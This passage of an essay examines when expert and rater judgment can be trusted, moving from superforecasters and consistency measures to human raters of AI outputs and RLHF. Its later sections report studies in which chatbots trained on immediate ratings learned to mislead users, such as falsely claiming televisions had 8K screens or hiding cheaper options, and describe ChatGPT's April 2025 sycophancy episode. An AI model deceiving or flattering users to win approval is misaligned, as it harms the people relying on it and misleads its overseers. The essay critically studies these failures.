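Another group of people may succeed where the experts failed. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, describe the "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in each year of the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament. If they had merely been lucky, their results should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they became more accurate after joining elite teams. Another study found that they were roughly 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts on the same questions. Intelligence analysts are on Shanteau's list of poor performers, so this example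 shows why we can't infer from one occupation's results that a task is unpredictable.

It is harder to show that validity is low, since a formula could fail because nobody has found the right cue. One kind of evidence is an argument about how the task works, such as the argument that competition between traders uses up public information about shares. Another would come from pairs of cases that look identical. If the two cases in each pair match on every observable cue, and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ across many pairs, then the highest accuracy anyone could achieve with those cues is

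$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.09, for example, no judge or formula could exceed an accuracy of 0.3. This limit does not depend on how well any expert performs. But real cases never match perfectly, and two patients who look identical to researchers may look different to an experienced nurse, so the calculated limit could be too low.

### Varied cases are not necessarily wicked

Commoncog, a business publication, objects to treating complicated work as wicked. It calls a field "ill-structured" when the same concept looks very different from one case to the next. For example, a heart attack can produce different symptoms in different patients, and a competitive advantage in one industry may look nothing like one in another. Commoncog argues that this variation is separate from the quality of feedback.

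Software engineers who estimate how long a new feature will take usually find out within weeks or months how long the work took, although every feature is different. A student could practise arithmetic, which has perfectly stable rules, without ever seeing the right answers. The engineers' work is less structured, but they get better feedback than that student.

An experiment also suggests that expertise can develop when problems lack a clear structure. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* compared experts with novices on a complex, moderately ill-structured problem. The experts chose fewer but more useful pieces of information, and their judgments were more accurate and more similar to one another.

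Varied cases still make learning slower. Someone who sees 200 cases of one kind can learn a lot about it, but if the cases fall into 50 kinds, they see an average of only four of each. The next case is also more likely to be of a new kind. So Commoncog is right to separate the two ideas, but when the work is ill-structured, an outsider should check more carefully whether the new case resembles past ones.

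### Must people learn from their own outcomes?

In collective learning, a group finds out what works and passes it on. Larrick and Feiler give the example of a poisonous mushroom, which people can learn to avoid without eating it. Medical students learn treatments from thousands of earlier studies before they see patients. A person can also reason from a theory that others have tested, as an engineer does when calculating whether a new bridge will stand.

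These examples show that people can judge well without seeing how their own judgments turned out, but somebody still had to discover what was true. An outsider can therefore ask where a person's knowledge came from and how it was checked. People also usually need practice to apply what they have been taught. A beginner who has read a textbook description of a poisonous mushroom may still not recognise one in poor light until someone has corrected a few mistakes.

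Skill can sometimes transfer between subjects. The superforecasters answered questions on too many topics to be experts in all of them, but they had general strengths, including open-mindedness and a willingness to update their forecasts often. However, Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one field rarely carries over to another, so the superforecasters' example is not a reason to trust experts outside their own fields.

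The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, can work well when information is scarce. One of their examples is the recognition heuristic. If you are asked which of two foreign cities is larger and have heard of only one, you choose that one. This often works because large cities are in the news more, and you can do it without having learned the size of any city.

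A simple rule can even be better than learning from a small amount of experience. Suppose a new shopkeeper assumes that she will have as many customers a day as the shop next door, and this guess is wrong by 3. Her daily numbers vary with a standard deviation of 12. If she used her own average instead, its typical error would be 12/√*n* after *n* days, so it would take

$$n = \left(\frac{12}{3}\right)^2 = 16$$

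days to become as accurate as the guess.

Kahneman and Klein agree that heuristics are often useful, and claim only that intuitions from them are less trustworthy than those rooted in specific experience. The recognition heuristic also depends on a valid cue, and will mislead someone who assumes a small town is large because they have heard of its football team. Gigerenzer's argument is therefore a good objection to the idea that people always need feedback, but not to the idea that they need an environment with useful regularities. To know whether a heuristic suits a new environment, someone eventually has to compare its answers with what happened.

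### What can stand in for a track record?

When nobody has recorded outcomes, people often rely on reputation or years of experience. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts with more of either give better advice. They compared how well life scientists expected themselves and one another to answer factual questions with how well they did. According to Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts*, Burgman thinks experience, publications and status don't show who will judge an unknown fact well. He says the only useful guide is how well the person has done on similar questions.

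*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a method in which experts answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows or will learn the answers. The analyst then combines the experts' judgments, giving more weight to those who did well. Good performance on seed questions is much better evidence than a reputation, as long as the seed questions resemble the real ones. Doing well on questions about next month would be weaker evidence that an expert can forecast the next 20 years.

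Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Agreement between experts can also mislead if they all learned the same mistake, but it is sometimes informative. In *Criteria for performance evaluation*, Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) asked 20 students to do mental arithmetic and 12 experienced golfers to putt a ball towards a target. Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average gave a similar order to ranking them by accuracy, with correlations of 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for putting. In both tasks, people already had a reasonable idea of what to do, so their errors partly cancelled out in the average.

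Inconsistency can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. Whatever the correct probability was, at least one estimate in each of those pairs must have been wrong by more than 10 points.

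Consistency alone is not enough, because a doctor could give every patient the same probability. David Weiss and Shanteau therefore combined it with discrimination, the ability to respond differently to different cases. Their index, from *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), is usually calculated as

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{mean square between different cases}}{\text{mean square between repeats of the same case}}$$

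The score is how much a person's judgments vary from case to case, divided by how much they vary when the same case comes up again. A higher score is better.

In an invented example, two doctors each rate three patients twice, from 0 for healthy to 100 for gravely ill. Dr Reed uses real signs of illness but is slightly inconsistent. Dr Stone uses the patient's height, which is unrelated to the illness.

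| Patient | True condition | Dr Reed's ratings | Dr Stone's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mildly ill | 20, 30 | 79, 81 |
| B | Moderately ill | 45, 55 | 19, 21 |
| C | Gravely ill | 70, 80 | 49, 51 |
| **Index** | | 1,250 / 50 = 25 | 1,800 / 2 = 900 |

Dr Stone scores 36 times as high as Dr Reed, even though Dr Stone thinks the mildly ill patient is the sickest. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, so the index is more useful for ruling people out than for showing that they are right.

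In their experiments, the index's ranking correlated with the accuracy ranking at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. This is fairly impressive for a measure that uses no information about the right answers or where the target was, but agreement with the group did better in both tasks. The tasks were also an easy test for the index, because a golfer can see the target and is unlikely to aim consistently at something else. A professional who relies on an irrelevant cue is making a very similar mistake, and the experiments don't show how often that happens.

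The index is also hard to interpret when it fails to separate experts from novices. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and scores were unrelated to flight experience. The pilots may have learned little about judging these risks from flying, or the index may have missed what they had learned. To find out, researchers would need to know how dangerous each scenario really was.

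## Do people who rate AI outputs find out whether they were right?

Companies that build AI systems hire people to judge what those systems produce. A rater might compare two answers to a medical question, give a video a mark out of five, or check a legal summary against a list of requirements. As with the emergency physician, we can ask what outcome would show that a rater's judgment was wrong, and whether the rater ever sees that outcome.

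### How ratings become training

One important use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, describe the general procedure:

1. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. Raters choose the answer they think is better.
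3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it writes answers that score highly.

In a common version of the third step, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ, and predicts that a rater will choose A with probability

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

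If 70 out of 100 raters choose output A over output B, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores A about 0.85 higher than B. The model learns only from those choices, so if most of the 70 raters overlooked a dangerous mistake in A, it will still learn to score A higher.

Kirk and colleagues reviewed research up to early 2023 and found that almost all projects hired crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Developers now also recruit professionals. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, hired over 30,000 people in 2025. A dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour, and a poet $150.

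### What raters hear back

Some of these contractors hear almost nothing about their work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former journalist who joined a Mercor project. She and several hundred others wrote questions, ideal answers, and long lists of what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for, and the project stopped two days after she started. She had no way to find out whether any mistake in her ideal answers later misled somebody.

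Raters may also lack the time to check. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A rater who loses money by looking up a fact has a good reason to rely on a first impression. Individual accounts like this don't show how common such conditions are.

Other projects give raters regular feedback, usually about whether they agree with somebody else. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of AI-written feedback on stories, raters completed a tutorial and then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had rated. After every batch, the researchers checked how often each rater agreed with the others and how long each rater took. They graded unusual raters' work by hand, and had other people redo about 360 responses from raters who failed the checks.

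Researchers also use audit items, questions with a known answer that they mix in with the real work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment in which two of each rater's nine tasks were audit items, and raters could earn bonuses. The researchers measured quality on the other seven by checking whether the rater chose the answer marked as preferred in an existing dataset. They used only pairs for which a reward model's confidence in that preference was above 90%. This is a reasonable way to catch people who click at random, but it leaves out the difficult pairs, on which a careful rater might have a good reason to disagree with the dataset.

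The "known" answer to a test question can be just the one most people gave. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its test questions for a subjective labelling task from items on which earlier workers had agreed. For one set of texts, 13 or 14 out of 15 people had given the same label. The questions were used only to check that new workers had a basic understanding of the task, which is fair. Using them to decide who has good judgment would be much riskier.

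In an invented example, a company tests two raters on 100 pairs of medical answers. Each pair has one correct answer, which is also the more polished one in 80 of the pairs. The company takes its answer key from earlier raters, who always chose the more polished answer.

| | Rater who checks the facts | Rater who goes by polish |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses the correct answer** | 100 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
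| **Matches the company's key** | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

If the pass mark is 90, the company will dismiss the better rater. If it instead tells her about each "mistake", she can learn to ignore the facts whenever the wrong answer reads better. Her feedback would be rapid and unequivocal, as Kahneman and Klein require, but she would develop real skill only at predicting the answer key.

If the company had taken the answer key from patients' confirmed diagnoses, the same audit would have taught raters something true about medicine. Choosing raters who agree with experts has the same limitation, because those raters can only be as reliable as the experts they match. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions a team that used a "super group" of raters chosen this way.

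Feedback from the people who ordered the work seems to change it. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for about a year as they wrote test conversations with a chatbot. One group worked inside IBM and talked directly to the researchers, while the other heard from them only through an intermediary. The first group's conversations were better, but fewer and less varied.

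The closer contact may not explain all of this difference, because IBM's own group was paid by the hour and the outside group per task. "Better" also partly meant that a conversation passed manual review. The study is good evidence that people can learn what a client wants, which is useful if the client is right.

### Four tasks compared

The table below compares what raters could find out in four kinds of work. It is a rough guide, because conditions vary between projects.

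| Task | Is there a correct answer? | When does it appear? | Does the rater see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code with tests** | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Within seconds or minutes | Yes, if the rater runs the tests |
| **Medical answer** | Yes for the facts, and often for whether the advice helped | The facts are in reference works already; the effect on the patient may take days or years | The facts, if there is time to look them up; the effect on the patient, hardly ever |
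| **Advice on a moral conflict** | People disagree about whether there is one | Some consequences appear over months or years, but the question of what was right may stay open | Almost never |
| **Research plan** | Partly: an experiment can fail, but its importance is a matter of judgment | After months or years | Rarely, unless the rater does the same research |

Code is the closest to chess. According to 凤凰网, software was an exception to worries about AI progress because a model can run its code, see whether it works and try again. Few other activities give such clear feedback, so AI developers pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. Even code is only partly kind, because a program can pass every test and still have a security hole.

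Rating a medical answer involves several tasks. A doctor may be excellent at spotting a wrong dose but poor at predicting whether a frightened reader will go to hospital. That would be another case of fractionated expertise, and a single overall mark for the answer would hide it.

### Preferences and predictions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell her parents that her brother has started gambling again. In one answer, the chatbot advises her to tell them, and in another, it advises her to talk to her brother first. A rater who prefers one answer could mean several things by it.

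A rater may just be saying which answer she would rather receive. She doesn't need predictive skill or experience of outcomes to do this, because she is reporting her own preference. She can still be careless or change her mind, so validity here could mean how well her rating matches what she would choose with more time and attention. Researchers could check this by asking her again later. Whether her preference resembles anyone else's depends on who the raters are, not on their skill.

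If a rater is guessing which answer the user would prefer, the user could tell her the same day whether she was right. If a company showed raters the users' own ratings, raters would have a fairly kind environment for learning this task.

She may instead be judging which answer would be better for the user. To measure the validity of the cues, someone must first decide what "better" means. It could mean that the brother stops gambling, that the family is still on good terms, or that the user has no regrets a year later. Validity is then how strongly what the rater can see in the text is related to the chosen outcome. It may be low, because the text contains little information about the brother or the parents.

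Measuring which answer helps the user more would also be difficult, because the user can follow only one of them. Researchers could randomly assign the two answers to many similar users and compare the outcomes, but that would be slow and would still depend on a value judgment about which outcome matters.

Finally, the rater may be judging which action is morally right. Even if moral questions have correct answers, there is no independent record of them to check her ratings against. A company can write its own standard and measure how closely her ratings follow it, but "validity" then means fidelity to that standard, and any dispute about right and wrong becomes a dispute about what the standard should say.

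Rating instructions often mix reports of a rater's own experience with predictions about other people. Kirk and colleagues found that the line between preferences and values was not always clear, and that many projects asked for answers that were helpful, honest and harmless. A rater can report whether she found an answer helpful, but to call it harmless she has to predict how it will affect people she will never meet.

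### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether three certified psychiatrists would agree when rating AI responses to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users and gave each to four models, producing 360 responses. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

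Jafari and colleagues measured inter-rater reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight factors, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

The average of several raters is more reliable than a single rating. With *k* raters and a single-rater reliability of *r*, its reliability is

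$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Across all the ratings, the reliability of a single psychiatrist was 0.269, rising to 0.525 for the average of three. It would take nine similar raters to reach 0.75, which counts as excellent, and 32 to reach it for the least reliable factor. Even then, excellent reliability would only mean that another panel of the same size would produce a similar average, which could still be wrong.

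Ratings were least reliable on whether a response made clear the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of responses a 2. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. This second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

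Jafari and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although their figures show slightly more disagreement about responses that might reinforce hallucinations. Ratings of responses that might support suicidal thoughts differed from their average by 0.598 points, compared with 0.602 for hallucinations and 0.461 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. These differences are modest on a five-point scale, but they suggest that the experts agreed least on some of the cases where a mistake would matter most.

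Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that they had different but coherent clinical philosophies. One put avoiding harm first, another wanted responses that would lead people to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. On this view, the average of their ratings is a compromise position that none of them holds. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more practice together would solve the problem, because it could produce "group conformity" instead of independent judgment.

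The psychiatrists also recognised that they would never see the outcomes. One said that a reassuring response might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another pointed out that the same response could help one patient and harm another, so each rater had to imagine who was reading it. Even seeing the outcomes might not have been enough. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

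This study shows that trained experts can disagree badly, and Jafari and colleagues claim no more than that when they call it an existence proof. Each of the three raters was the only one representing their philosophy, so we can't tell whether a difference comes from the philosophy or the person. Nobody rated the same response twice, so we also can't tell how much of the disagreement came from raters being inconsistent with themselves. And people can give coherent reasons for a judgment afterwards even if those reasons didn't produce it.

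The strict psychiatrist gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as seeing the most harm. But they also say that 5 was the best score on every scale. If so, this psychiatrist saw the least harm and was not consistently strict.

The low reliability may also overstate the problem for RLHF. The measure counts two raters as disagreeing when one is always a point stricter than the other, even though both would choose the same response from any pair. A study of raters comparing responses would be needed to show how much disagreement remains.

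### What explicit standards change

Experts agreed much more in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The paper comes from Forum AI, the first author's organisation, which builds evaluations of this kind. Its method partly resembles that of the research on neonatal nurses. The team interviewed senior experts about particular AI responses, using techniques adapted from cognitive task analysis, and turned their reasoning into written standards.

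Two other experts then applied the standards independently to AI responses about the news. Goldfarb and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They aimed for at least 0.67.

| What the experts judged | Agreement on new cases |
|---|---|
| What type of source a response cited | 0.83 |
| Whether a state controlled the source | 0.69 |
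| Whether the response was politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Which way a response leaned, if it was not neutral | 0.65 |

By the same measure, the three psychiatrists' overall agreement was 0.147. The written standards may not explain the difference, because the psychiatrists also had detailed descriptions of every score. Their task was also harder, since judging whether a reply to a suicidal person is safe is much more difficult than saying whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank. To find out how much the standards contributed, Goldfarb and colleagues would have needed a comparable pair of experts who judged the same responses without the standards.

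Still, standards could help. If the psychiatrists' instructions had said "give at least 4 only if the response states that it comes from an AI", they would probably have agreed about nearly every response on that factor. Their disagreement about whether such reminders are necessary would have come up when somebody wrote the rule, rather than in the ratings.

High agreement does not show that a rule is good. Raters told to prefer whichever answer contains more words would agree perfectly. Goldfarb and colleagues revise their standards when experts disagree persistently, which can remove real ambiguity but will also favour rules that are easy to apply. They acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that another equally qualified panel might set different standards. They also train automated judges to reproduce the experts' labels, so any error the experts share would count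 as correct.

Goldfarb and colleagues defend the use of experts by citing Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. They suggest that important tasks in several fields, including intelligence analysis, may meet these conditions, although Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the poor performers. Both could be right if analysts' expertise is fractionated, meaning that they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. But Goldfarb and colleagues do not show that their own experts learned from outcomes. They say that Forum AI favours people whose work involves having their conclusions challenged, which is different from finding out whether those conclusions were right.

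### Judging research before anyone knows how it turns out

It may take years to discover whether a research plan was worth pursuing. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), 50 people with relevant graduate degrees or expertise compared pairs of reports that an AI system had written after running preliminary experiments. Five people judged each of the ten pairs. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

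Suppose every expert has the same probability *q* of picking the better report, and they judge independently. Two of them will agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This equals 0.58 both when *q* = 0.7 and when *q* = 0.3, so we would expect the observed level of agreement whether each expert was right 70% of the time or wrong 70% of the time. The majority of five would pick the better report about 84% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second.

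Experts can do worse than chance if most of them favour a quality, such as fluent writing, that goes with weaker work. Artiles and colleagues used the experts only to check an AI judge, which matched the experts' majority choice on eight of the ten pairs. This is evidence that the judge behaves like an expert, but it doesn't show whether either can recognise good research. Several members of the team have ties to a company that develops research tools.

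In the same paper, Artiles and colleagues checked a scoring system against later events. They built it using only papers from before 2025, then looked at whether its highest-ranked combinations of ideas appeared in papers published in 2025. One version picked combinations that did so about 36 times as often as chance would. This shows that the system can predict what researchers will write about, but it doesn't show whether the ideas were any good. Artiles and colleagues say the strongest evidence would come from seeing whether such ideas become productive lines of research, which would take years.

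In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used raters who knew the research questions unusually well. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little help. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using its AI model, and a separate budget for experiments. People who had spent months on the original papers then graded the results as if for a major conference. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1, both clear rejections.

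Unlike most raters, these people had already tried to answer the same question and knew how their own experiments had turned out. However, they knew that an AI had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach, and they co-wrote the evaluation. The study covered only two papers, too few to show much about how reliably such people could separate good research from mediocre work.

Ordinary peer review is less reliable than its formality suggests. Kirgis and colleagues describe two occasions when the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts.

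### The case for trusting raters

Raters can use skills they learned outside rating. A dermatologist may have spent years comparing her first impressions with biopsy results. When she rates an AI model's description of a mole in a photograph, she can use a skill she developed in a kind environment, even if nobody ever tells her whether her rating was right. The same is true of an engineer who checks a calculation or a lawyer who knows how courts have treated a clause.

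This works to the extent that the cues in the rating task match those she learned from. Jafari and colleagues point out that clinicians normally use a patient's body language, posture and long-term history, while the psychiatrists in their study had only a piece of text. A psychiatrist who judges risk well in the consulting room may judge it much less well without most of these cues.

Raters can also benefit because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. Similarly, a rater might notice that an essay contradicts itself or cites a source that does not exist, without being able to write a better essay.

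Kirgis and colleagues found some evidence that finding faults in research is easier than doing good research. Their agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as human experts later did, but the agents could not fix the problems. However, both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. The AI reviewers also listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important, so recognising which fault ruins a paper may be a separate skill from finding faults.

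Checking helps much less when the answer depends on the future. A rater can check in a few minutes whether a plan to revive a town's economy adds up its costs correctly. But predicting whether the plan would bring people back is no easier for the rater than for whoever wrote it.

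## What happens when AI is trained on ratings given before the outcome is known?

A rater judging a plan to revive a town has to predict whether it will work, and she gets most of her evidence from the plan itself. If the plan gives encouraging figures and leaves out the risks, she will probably expect a better result and rate it higher.

Rating plans before their outcomes are known would do limited harm if a rater were marking only a few, written by people who knew nothing about her. The harm is more serious in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because the developer adjusts the AI system towards whatever raters score highly. An answer can earn a high score by leading to a good result or just by making raters expect one, and a rating given in advance doesn't distinguish between the two. A confident tone may have been a useful cue at first, but it becomes less informative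 once training has added it to good and bad answers alike. Similarly, a sign that a share is cheap becomes less useful once enough traders act on it.

The typhoid physician also spoiled the evidence that should have tested his judgment, but he did so by changing the outcome. A chatbot that describes an ordinary television as 8K (a very high screen resolution) changes only what the buyer expects, and the buyer can discover the error after taking the set home. Waiting for the outcome can therefore expose a chatbot's misleading answer, but it would not have exposed the physician's error.

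Some advice changes the outcome. If a chatbot tells a student that a course suits her, she may work harder and do well because she believed it. The advice would have helped her, but her success would not show that the course suited her better than other courses.

### A television without the right screen

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call a rater's prediction of the outcome "foresight". They compare it with "hindsight", when the rater has seen the outcome or a simulation of it. In simplified form, the two values are

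$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s p(s)\,U(s,a)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, *a* is what the person does, and *U* is how well that action turns out in that state. After reading the answer, the person assigns each state a probability *b*(*s*). The simulation assigns each state a probability *p*(*s*) without using the answer, so a misleading answer can change *b* but not *p*.

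In one of their examples, a buyer needs an 8K television and none of the three on sale has that resolution. Liang and colleagues measure utility as follows:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1.
- Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

Suppose a false assurance leaves the buyer 90% sure that the cheapest set has an 8K screen.

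| | False assurance | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| **What the buyer does** | Buys the set | Leaves without buying |
| **Utility the buyer expects** | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0 |
| **Utility the buyer gets** | −1 | 0 |

A buyer who rates the chatbot straight away will prefer the false assurance, even if it isn't very convincing, because the expected utility is above 0 once the buyer is more than 50% sure. If a reward model used these utilities as scores, it would predict that 69% of raters choose the false answer before the purchase and 27% after it.

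Liang and colleagues' chatbot trained on immediate ratings wrongly stated that two of the TVs had 8K screens, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly stated that none did.

### Simulated shoppers, diners and students

Liang and colleagues built chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features, such as a laptop's battery life or the freshness of a restaurant's fish. The chatbot had the full list, in which some entries were "not specified", and the customer had to ask it about the features.

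The chatbots were language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 70 billion played the customers and simulated what happened after they made their choices. The procedure for shopping was:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. For an immediate rating, the customer then chooses the shop with the better service.
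3. For a hindsight rating, the customer first finds out whether the purchase has the required feature.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these comparisons.

These were the results for the smaller shopping chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
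| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model simulating outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that almost every simulated customer liked but that served them very badly. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed and would have done better to buy nothing.

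A different training method, without a separate reward model, gave utilities of −0.51 and 0.18. For restaurants and courses, immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight ratings raised utility. But all three tasks used the same design, with a hidden list and one required feature, so they are not fully independent tests.

The effects also spread beyond shopping. The original model scored 0.57 on a benchmark for recognising false statements in answers to questions. Its score fell to 0.50 after shopping training with immediate ratings, but was 0.58 after training with hindsight ratings.

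Hindsight did not make the chatbots fully honest. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it, for a utility of about 0.81 (770/950). If the customer had then checked the dishwasher, it would have had the right racks. Customers learned only about what they had bought, so this kind of hindsight did not penalise the chatbot for hiding a better option. Liang and colleagues also tried giving customers information about all the options, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

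### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots with 200 people, about half using each. Participants looked for an item with a required feature and chose their questions from a short menu. They rated the service, and buyers then found out whether their item had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the item.

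| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before the outcome (1 to 5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after the outcome (1 to 5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **Utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings differed by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.14, which is too small a difference to distinguish the chatbots. A company that relied on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people much better.

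Liang and colleagues found that people's first ratings of the hindsight chatbot were related to the utility they got. They found no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction. We would expect this if such training makes satisfaction a less valid cue, but the study had no untrained chatbot for comparison.

The human results make the simulations more believable, as does a separate check in which the simulated customer agreed with the majority of people in all ten scenarios. But ten is a small sample, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still do so in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

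The choices were also much simpler than most that people seek advice on. Participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, and its "outcome" was a fact already on the chatbot's list. Real buyers may care about several features, change their minds or discover a fault after a year. The study shows that immediate ratings can reward misleading answers in small models, but not how often this happens in larger systems whose developers use many other checks.

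### An earlier experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

After RLHF, raters approved more of the models' outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose from 30% to 48%, and the share of wrong answers about the passages that they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points. The raters spent at least as much time as before, so laziness does not explain the change.

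Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model did not receive the passage. A model that cannot find the right answer has little chance of raising its score by being correct, but it can still do so by sounding convincing.

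Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the training with the full passages, a newer model and different prompts, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the same model and prompts but the shortened passages, accuracy hardly improved. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, which had been the sign of trouble in the original version, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result.

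They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, so they have not shown that every finding was wrong. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly this incentive affects ordinary RLHF.

I expect the risk to be greatest where the experiment was least realistic. When nobody can yet know the answer to a long-horizon question, a reward model has no more access to that answer than one that was never given the passage.

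### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in late April 2025. The model's answers became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Someone who asks whether to quit her job can give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up long before she knows whether quitting was a good idea.

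User ratings also affected the decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI gave the trial more weight. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' intuition was right this time, but the story has the same weakness as the nurses' remembered cases, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers doubted updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI also gives no figures for how much each change contributed, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that users' approval can hide a problem, but weaker evidence that their ratings were the main cause.

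### When people misjudge what has already happened

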